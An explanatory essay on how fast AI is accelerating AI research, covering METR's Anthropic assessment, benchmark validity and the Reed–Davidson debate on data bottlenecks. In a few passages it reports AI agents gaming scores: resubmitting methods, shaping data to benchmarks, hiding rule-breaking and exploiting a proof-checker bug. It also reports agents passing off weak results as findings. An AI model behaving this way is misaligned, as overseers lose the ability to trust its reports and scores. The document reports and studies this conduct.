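Published incidents can't show how often agents act on the wrong target, because nobody counts the sessions in which the agent deleted the right thing. The closest figures come from Anthropic's research arm, in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. The other 24% includes every kind of failure, so if the success figure is right, wrong-target errors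 spoiled fewer than 24% of sessions. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have missed some of the same errors as the agent.

Claude can also identify things that people have trouble finding. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the machines. Without a list of possible causes to consult, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two to three days of work.

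The three deletions were also easy to notice, but an error in AI research can be much harder to spot. Suppose an evaluation program keeps loading yesterday's checkpoint because somebody forgot to clear a temporary folder. Every new training method then appears to make no difference, and the agent may discard a good one, with no crash or customer complaint to reveal the mistake. Incident reports provide the least evidence about errors of this kind, which would do the most damage to a self-improvement loop because later work builds on them.

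### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's figures suggest that the company benefits considerably from its agents, which would be unexpected if wrong-target errors were already holding back AI research severely. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

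Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

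Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew. The company now has Claude check every proposed change as well, and estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The check gives engineers useful outside correction on code they wrote, but it is probably less independent when Claude wrote the code.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

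METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a self-improvement loop at an AI company. Between August and October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress, and not just individual employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

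The main public measurement uses an index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the day most employees got access was a useful date for these unreleased models, since a model can start helping with research long before the public sees it.

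Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| What the figure describes | Compared with | Estimate |
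|---|---|---|
| Rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| The same, with other reasonable assumptions | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models added to the data | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |
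| Employees' own output, March 2026 poll | Working without AI | about 4 times |
| Employees' speed at their own work, October 2026 polls | Working without AI | about 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |

The first four rows describe the company's progress and the last three describe individual work, so the figures don't contradict one another. An engineer who sets up an experiment twelve times faster may still wait just as long for the training run. The October figure is very rough, since it comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji.

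METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed with the conclusion. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It was much less certain of its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring had probably mattered most.

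Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't check whether METR looked for grounding errors or similar problems.

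An earlier disclosure shows how much can depend on information the public doesn't see. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

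#### What a doubling implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and that their growth rates add up. If algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

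Researchers' labour is only one of the things that produce better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI speeds up only labour, it has to multiply labour by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes the speed-up in algorithms to be 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the increase needed today at perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

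Neither METR nor Cotra discusses grounding, but these estimates bear on it because the measured rate of progress already reflects any time Anthropic loses to wrong files, stale logs and mislabelled results. If METR is roughly right, a self-improvement loop can accelerate while its agents still make grounding errors.

People are still part of this loop, however. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Those people presumably catch some of its mistakes. A company that removed them would work faster but no longer catch those mistakes, and METR's figures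 can't show which effect would be larger.

### Whether the scores describe the intended ability

METR's estimate also depends on benchmarks, mostly of tasks with clear answers. If models have improved more on such tasks than on research as a whole, scores could rise twice as fast while research ability rises more slowly. METR calls the link between scores and broader ability uncertain and notes that Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the tests. Understanding AI similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest of METR's own tasks, which made it hard to tell whether an apparent acceleration was real. By November, the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

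Salvaggio connects the gains on checkable tasks to the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions that a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. This produces real improvements in code and mathematics, but those improvements don't show that the model has gotten better at the other things it would need to drive its own development.

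#### Code that passes tests but not review

In SWE-bench, a model is given a real bug report and the program it concerns, and has to fix the bug. The fix is checked with the program's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years.

The tests check less than a person would. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. METR then studied SWE-bench itself in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions for three projects. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written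 solutions that their projects had once accepted.

The study covered models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may do better. Unlike human programmers, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after the review. Still, a company that used the test score to estimate how many changes its projects would accept would have been wrong by a factor of about two. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug when it has only satisfied the tests, the report is wrong, and running the same tests again won't reveal the error.

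#### Success on measurable safety problems

Chen and colleagues had more success, partly because they took precautions against this problem. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and revealing private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

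The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies these fractions before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by solving only the easiest version of the problem.

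The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark too. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained models in nearly all open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

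Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of two points, the top method would typically score about five points too high.

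Some agents exploited this variation by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. Others built training data to resemble the benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule. Monitoring detected cheating, including these cases, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. These agents pursued the score at the expense of the ability it was supposed to measure, which is a different failure from confusing one object with another.

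An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows why results should be tested in other settings. Agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, but an automated loop that selected methods by this score alone would still have adopted it.

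#### Open-ended research

Chen and colleagues' agents started with a definition of success, which researchers often have to work out for themselves. In August, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and further credit for running experiments. The papers' own authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

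The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had understood the questions and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small data sets they put together by hand or generated, and presented the negative results as real findings.

This failure was mostly one of judgement, but it also has something in common with a grounding error. The agents reported a negative result on a small artificial data set as a fact about the original hypothesis, when it was a fact about that data set. They found the right files easily but did not recognise that their experiment was too weak to test the hypothesis.

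Warnings from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The agents submitted their drafts for review dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. So for outside correction to work, the system has to change course in response.

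Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The developers have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence that AI systems skilled at engineering in mid-2026 were not also skilled at research, but weak evidence about how long that gap will last.

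#### Choosing between ideas

Recursive self-improvement also requires choosing which ideas to pursue before their results are known. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people when someone else has specified the experiment, but that it is still far behind them in judging which goals to pursue. The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also stuck with unpromising ideas, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

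Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents are better at finding good ideas by testing many than at judging which are promising beforehand. They can find a good method for reducing deception by trying 150 and keeping the one with the best score. When experiments take little time and compute, testing many ideas can largely make up for weaker judgement about which to try. It can't do so for a large training run that a company can afford only once.

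The proposals that models write show a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success, and proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. These ratings were predictions, so the experts could have undervalued some unusual ideas.

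Coding skill is an uncertain guide to this kind of judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, with their scores on a separate test of judgement in long tasks. GPT-5.5 came eighth in coding and second in judgement, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth in coding and tenth in judgement. The scores were positively correlated, but with so few models the correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89.

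Anthropic also has more encouraging evidence from 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But this selection favored the models, because the researchers had chosen badly in every case. On 127 occasions when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

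Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. It also argues that a lack of judgement might not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people did only the 5% of the work that involves choosing directions, at the same speed as before, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. That speedup would be enough to raise concerns about a fast takeoff even if models never developed good judgement.

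The loop is harder to run without judgement when it involves testing whether a successor is better at research. Chen and colleagues could check the agents' progress on deception or sycophancy with a benchmark the agents couldn't see. The closest equivalent for research ability is to give the new model an open question and have experts judge its answer. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent worked for six days, and each review then took days. If no quicker test can replace this one, every generation will have to wait for its result, but a wait of a few weeks would still allow a takeoff within a few years.

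## Expert judgement on whether the real world is a lasting bottleneck

AI companies can test much of AI research inside a data centre, but they can test few other jobs there. Experts therefore disagree about how soon AI would outperform people at almost any job once it took over AI research. Some expect this within a year or so. Others think it would take years longer, because AI would first have to practise those jobs in the real world.

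Two essays from 2026 give the fullest arguments. In May, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can't become superintelligent in all areas without long contact with the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In September, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, argued the opposite in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*. He thinks a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it, and that AI would then quickly learn most other work.

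Reed and Davidson agree on more than their titles suggest. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years. Davidson accepts that a lack of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research, which has to come before an intelligence explosion. Both write about data and do not discuss grounding.

### Practice and missing records

Reed points out that AI's abilities are uneven. Models outscored law graduates on the bar exam while still losing at noughts and crosses, which suggests they get good only at what they practise. Much of that practice comes from reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. At Mechanize, a company that builds them, an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed doubts that such piecemeal work can quickly produce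 AI that is good at everything.

Most jobs are also hard to turn into practice material, because people have written about their work without recording how they do it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself. Being able to learn from fewer examples doesn't help when there are none, which Reed thinks is true of most tasks.

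Missing records could also lead to grounding errors, although Reed doesn't say so. A mechanic who reads "tighten the lower bolt" in a repair manual has to work out which bolt that is. A model may read this instruction thousands of times without ever seeing anyone pick out the right bolt.

### Learning algorithms and trained models

Davidson accepts that trained models transfer badly to new tasks, but argues that learning algorithms, the procedures that produce those models, transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind it, AlphaZero, can learn either game. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna but also works for string theory.

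Davidson expects automated researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. They could do this inside a data centre, then use the algorithm to learn real jobs from a modest amount of real data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed vastly more data.

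Davidson's examples show that learning algorithms can transfer, but none closely matches the transfer the argument depends on, in which an algorithm developed on digital tasks learns physical ones from few examples. AlphaZero practised on enormous numbers of simulated games with exact rules, so its success in Go doesn't show that an algorithm can learn messy tasks from few examples. Robot models built on transformers still need thousands of hours of recordings. Human learning did transfer widely, from hunting to mathematics, but evolution had tested it in the physical world from the start.

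There is also no clear trend to extrapolate. Reed thinks that most gains in efficiency have come from better data, and Davidson admits that it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. Davidson therefore relies partly on other routes. For example, a system might learn on the job by building up a store of internal "thoughts" richer than words, or generate its own practice material from a few real examples. The human brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long AI would take to achieve it.

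### Judging a learning algorithm without real tasks

Reed considers whether AI could first invent a better way to learn, but doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without testing them on a diverse set of real problems like the one evolution had.

This is too strong as a general claim. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that researchers first tested the transformer on translation, and reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, but both proved useful far beyond those tasks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also suggests new measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Davidson would develop an algorithm on code and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar digital tasks, such as using specialised accounting software and confusing government computer systems,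 and on a few real-world tasks.

A weaker version of Reed's claim is more plausible. An agent working on software often finds out within seconds whether a change worked, but in a factory it might wait three weeks, during which other people have changed other things. The algorithm that learns best from quick, clear feedback may not learn best from slow, confusing feedback, so the one that does best in digital tests could be the wrong choice for the factory.

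A modest number of real tasks could show which algorithm learns better. Suppose algorithm A is better than algorithm B on 70% of real tasks. If a company compares them on 21 tasks chosen at random, A will do better on most of them about 97% of the time. Choosing between algorithms therefore takes far less real-world data than learning every job. But if each task takes two months to show which algorithm learned better, the comparison will still take two months even if the company runs all the tasks at once.

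### Signals that only a market produces

Reed's more speculative argument comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. On this view, markets reveal what people want through what they choose to buy, and this information doesn't exist until they choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent system couldn't simulate it. Reed gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium. Reed plans for weeks before each game, but other players' moves soon make the plan useless. Similarly, an AI company could only learn whether its model can run a restaurant by having it run one.

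Reed's argument explains why nobody can simulate a market perfectly, but people open restaurants without a perfect simulation. An AI would only have to learn from its customers as well as a human owner does, and Reed gives no reason why it would need more customers than a person to learn the same thing. But finding out whether customers come back takes months, however clever the owner is. An AI that ran a thousand restaurants could compare their results, but it would still have to wait for them.

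Reed acknowledges that AI companies can get some market signals without selling anything. Anthropic is its own customer for code, and to some extent for marketing and legal work. A company could also build factories and have its workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this would be slow and expensive enough to limit the pace of an intelligence explosion.

### What 1,000 people could record in four months

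Davidson proposes having 1,000 people in each job wear cameras and record their screens for four months. That would produce about 333 years of experience per job, so Davidson's figure of 300 years is about right.

But these years are made up of four-month recordings. If decisions take three months to show results, the recordings include outcomes only for those made in the first month, about a quarter of the total. If they take longer than four months, no recording shows both a decision and its outcome. This hardly matters for call-centre workers, who often know within minutes whether they have solved a problem, but it matters much more for people who design chips or run clinical trials. Their employers' older records could fill some of the gaps.

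Recording people at work would be expensive but probably affordable. Someone who works full time for four months records about 670 hours. Paying 1,000 people in one job an extra $10 an hour would cost about $6.7 million, and doing the same for 5,000 jobs would cost about $33.5 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing.

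Watching people work may not be enough to teach an AI what to do. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, warns that records of other people's actions lack causal information that a system needs to make its own decisions. For example, a mechanic being filmed may replace a pump because of a faint noise the camera didn't pick up. A model trained on the video could learn to replace pumps without learning when they need replacing.

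Reed gave Transformer a less optimistic estimate, using the chip manufacturer TSMC as an example. Even if every employee wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects it would take months to collect enough data to begin. The first attempt would then fail, and people would need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed thinks these problems could delay a takeoff by several years.

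Much of this disagreement is about how many rounds of recording and training are needed. If each round takes six months, two take a year and six take three years. Davidson's forecast holds if the first or second round succeeds. Peter McIntyre, whose company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning environments, told Transformer that there are too few experts to design good tasks, and that working too fast would "just produce slop". This supports Reed's account of current methods, but Davidson expects better methods.

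### How much a lack of data would slow the software phase

Real-world jobs come last in Davidson's sequence. During the software intelligence explosion, AI would mostly work on AI research, and Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of this phase. AI companies have unlimited access to AI research as it happens, so they can study each failure and create practice material for it. Better algorithms also reduce the data needed, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

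One of the two main slowdowns Davidson expects comes from the limits of human data. Companies currently improve their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations, but these methods can't take it much beyond the level of the best people. AI would then have to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking longer about each one.

The other slowdown, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax", concerns new techniques. Models are so good at working with the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a few papers by the inventor wouldn't be enough for a system that learns slowly. The AI might therefore be worse at research with its own invention than with the transformer.

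Davidson argues that each slowdown makes every step harder by about the same proportion, so the steps can still get shorter. Suppose the first five steps take 8, 4, 2, 1 and ½ months, or 15.5 months in total. If every step takes 50% longer, the total is about 23 months, and each step is still half as long as the one before. If every step instead takes two extra months, the total is 25.5 months. The two totals are close after five steps, but after ten they are 24 months with the proportional slowdown and 36 months with the fixed delay, compared with 16 months with neither. Ord emphasises generation time because of this effect of fixed delays.

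Davidson's limit of a factor of two is therefore reasonable if the loop can get nearly all its data from inside the company, but it is a judgement, not a calculation. It also covers only data, and Davidson says a lack of computing power could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion, because some algorithmic advances work better when companies also train larger models.

### A year to learn most jobs

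Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software phase. One obstacle is that companies may not share their data, which many regard as their main advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay enough to persuade them, perhaps with shares. Or a company could have an AI trained on its data for its own use only. Employees, owners and the law might still cause delays, but once one company had automated its work, its competitors would find it hard not to do the same.

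If companies refuse to pool their data, the AI has much less to learn from. A business with 20 people in a role could record less than seven years of experience in four months, while 1,000 people could record 333 years. Seven years would be plenty for many jobs if the AI learned as efficiently as a person, but far too little if it learned like today's models. The forecast of a year therefore depends on whether Davidson is right about the new learning algorithm.

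It also depends on what the job requires. An AI that has learned plumbing from videos still needs a robot that can do the work, and current robots often fail at movements they appear to understand. Safety can slow the learning itself. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which self-driving cars took decades to develop because safety limited how fast each version could learn from the road. A year seems possible for much office work but optimistic for physical or dangerous work.

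### Observations that would favour each side

The table lists observations that could help decide between Reed's and Davidson's views. Evidence that today's models need a lot of data doesn't settle the disagreement, because Reed and Davidson agree about many current facts.

| What to observe | Result that would favour Davidson | Result that would favour Reed |
|---|---|---|
| A new learning algorithm developed only on code and mathematics | It also learns unfamiliar software and a few physical jobs quickly | Each new kind of task needs its own adjustments |
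| Hours of real practice needed to learn a new job | They fall towards what a person needs | They stay many times higher |
| Customers' results after a large rise in benchmark scores | They improve by a similar amount, even in jobs the AI didn't practise | They improve only in jobs the AI practised |
| AI research that uses techniques invented by AI | Models master them without a large body of human explanations | Models do worse with them and recover slowly |

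*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older blog post, also suggested watching what kind of research work AI does and how much the best models depend on data from people. The first has changed a great deal. AI did only routine coding when the post appeared, but Anthropic now says that Claude leads more than a quarter of its model research. There is less agreement about the second. Companies are training on more AI-generated data, but they are also spending more on human experts.

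### Google DeepMind's list of frictions

*From AGI to ASI* describes seven things that could slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, and what might counter each. The last column of the table, which isn't from that report, sorts them by kind.

| Friction | Possible counter | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Synthetic data, simulations, more efficient learning | Data |
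| AI needs more money, chips and energy than the world can supply | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | Cost |
| Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, some of them found by AI | Method |
| Research gets harder as the field matures | More AI researchers, and better ones | Cost |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw observations | Large groups of AI systems, learning by interacting with the world | Grounding and delay |
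| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps to create and run tests | Outside correction |
| Governments or companies slow AI down on purpose | Economic and military competition | Politics |

The report doesn't rank these frictions and treats the size of each as an open question, but it argues that AI could offset some of the rising difficulty of research. By one estimate, keeping up the historical pace of progress in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the computing power available to AI, adjusted for efficiency, grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

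The fifth friction, which the report calls the abstraction barrier, is the only one that directly involves grounding. Today's models learn concepts such as force from people who had already worked them out. According to the report, it is doubtful that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. To go beyond human concepts, AI might need "grounded concept discovery", or finding useful new concepts in raw sensor data. The AI would then have to check these concepts against the physical world, at the speed of chemical reactions and other natural processes.

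Patel proposes nearly the same experiment as a measure of progress, asking how quickly an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could discover general relativity. If the AI failed, it would be hard to tell whether it was unable to form the concept or had too little evidence that the concept was needed, because it would lack later observations such as precise measurements of Mercury's orbit.

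The report concludes that the abstraction barrier could add a "linear slowdown" and hold the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. But slow experiments would stop AI from accelerating only if the gains per experiment also stopped growing.

The sixth friction, the evaluation problem, is close to Reed's concern about misleading scores. The report describes a study in which AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. The score no longer measured success on the original problem, but the agents knew they had changed the problem, so the cause was a bad goal and not a grounding error.

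### Why Patel, Erdil and Naam disagree

Reed named Patel in May as someone with similar views. According to Transformer, Patel had also said that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of demonstrations by human experts in every field. But in November, Patel (2026) announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

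Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but AI solved the problem without that ability. Patel argues that this weakness matters even less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands them.

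The comparison is good evidence that AI can make great progress wherever it can easily check its answers. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AI research, because a proof checker establishes whether a proof is correct, while results from a small training run may not hold in a large one. Patel replies that AI research has reliable measures too, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at research.

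Patel also funded a study of why the first stage of model training improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, work that didn't require experts in other fields. This counts against Reed's view that progress depends on deploying AI widely. But the study covered public collections of text, and filtering can't supply data on jobs that nobody has recorded. It also can't raise data above the human level, where Davidson expects improvement to become harder.

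Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he sees a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years and a 50% chance that AI will have automated all work by 2040. An explosion would require the feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that it would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion above 50% and expects AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated.

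Erdil's objection concerns the strength of the loop, so it would still apply if AI never picked out the wrong object. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Success at games would support Davidson's argument about learning algorithms if AI could learn each new game in a few hours, but it would be little evidence either way if AI first needed millions of practice games.

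Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, bases his doubts on diminishing returns. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, but says that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* illustrates this kind of limit with a factory. Suppose a company spends $5 million to make a $10-million-a-year process 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so recovering the cost takes almost 17 years. The savings pay for further research, but far too slowly to set off an explosion.

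Naam acknowledges that his estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but their figures of 9% and 15% suggest that making it less than twice as strong would be enough. Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Salvaggio notes that METR was very uncertain how much of this was due to AI. The doubling makes the most pessimistic estimates of the loop's strength harder to defend, though it isn't a runaway explosion.

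In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run models on many chips, which will make experiments much easier. But Lambert doesn't think this will make the models very different in kind. Reed likewise told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms. If AI is weaker at new ideas than at engineering, that counts most against Davidson's forecast, which relies on AI inventing a much better way to learn.

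### What scientists' own reports could show

Scientists who already use AI can identify the bottlenecks in their work. For example, they might say that AI gives them more hypotheses than they can test, which would fit the view that AI speeds up thinking more than experiments.

They could also estimate how much time AI saves them. A scientist who saves eight hours in a 40-hour week does the same work in 32 hours, which is 1.25 times as fast. But people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

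A growing backlog of untested hypotheses does not prove that testing has become slower. Suppose a laboratory used to generate ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI, it generates fifteen and tests twelve. Its backlog grows by three a month, although it is testing 20% more than before. The backlog might not even be a problem if AI helped the laboratory choose the best twelve to test.

Self-reports can show where scientists feel held up, but not whether the limit will last. Researchers would have to measure how long tests take and whether that time falls as AI improves. They would also have to record why laboratories repeat tests, because slow experiments and repeated tests of the wrong sample create backlogs that look the same.
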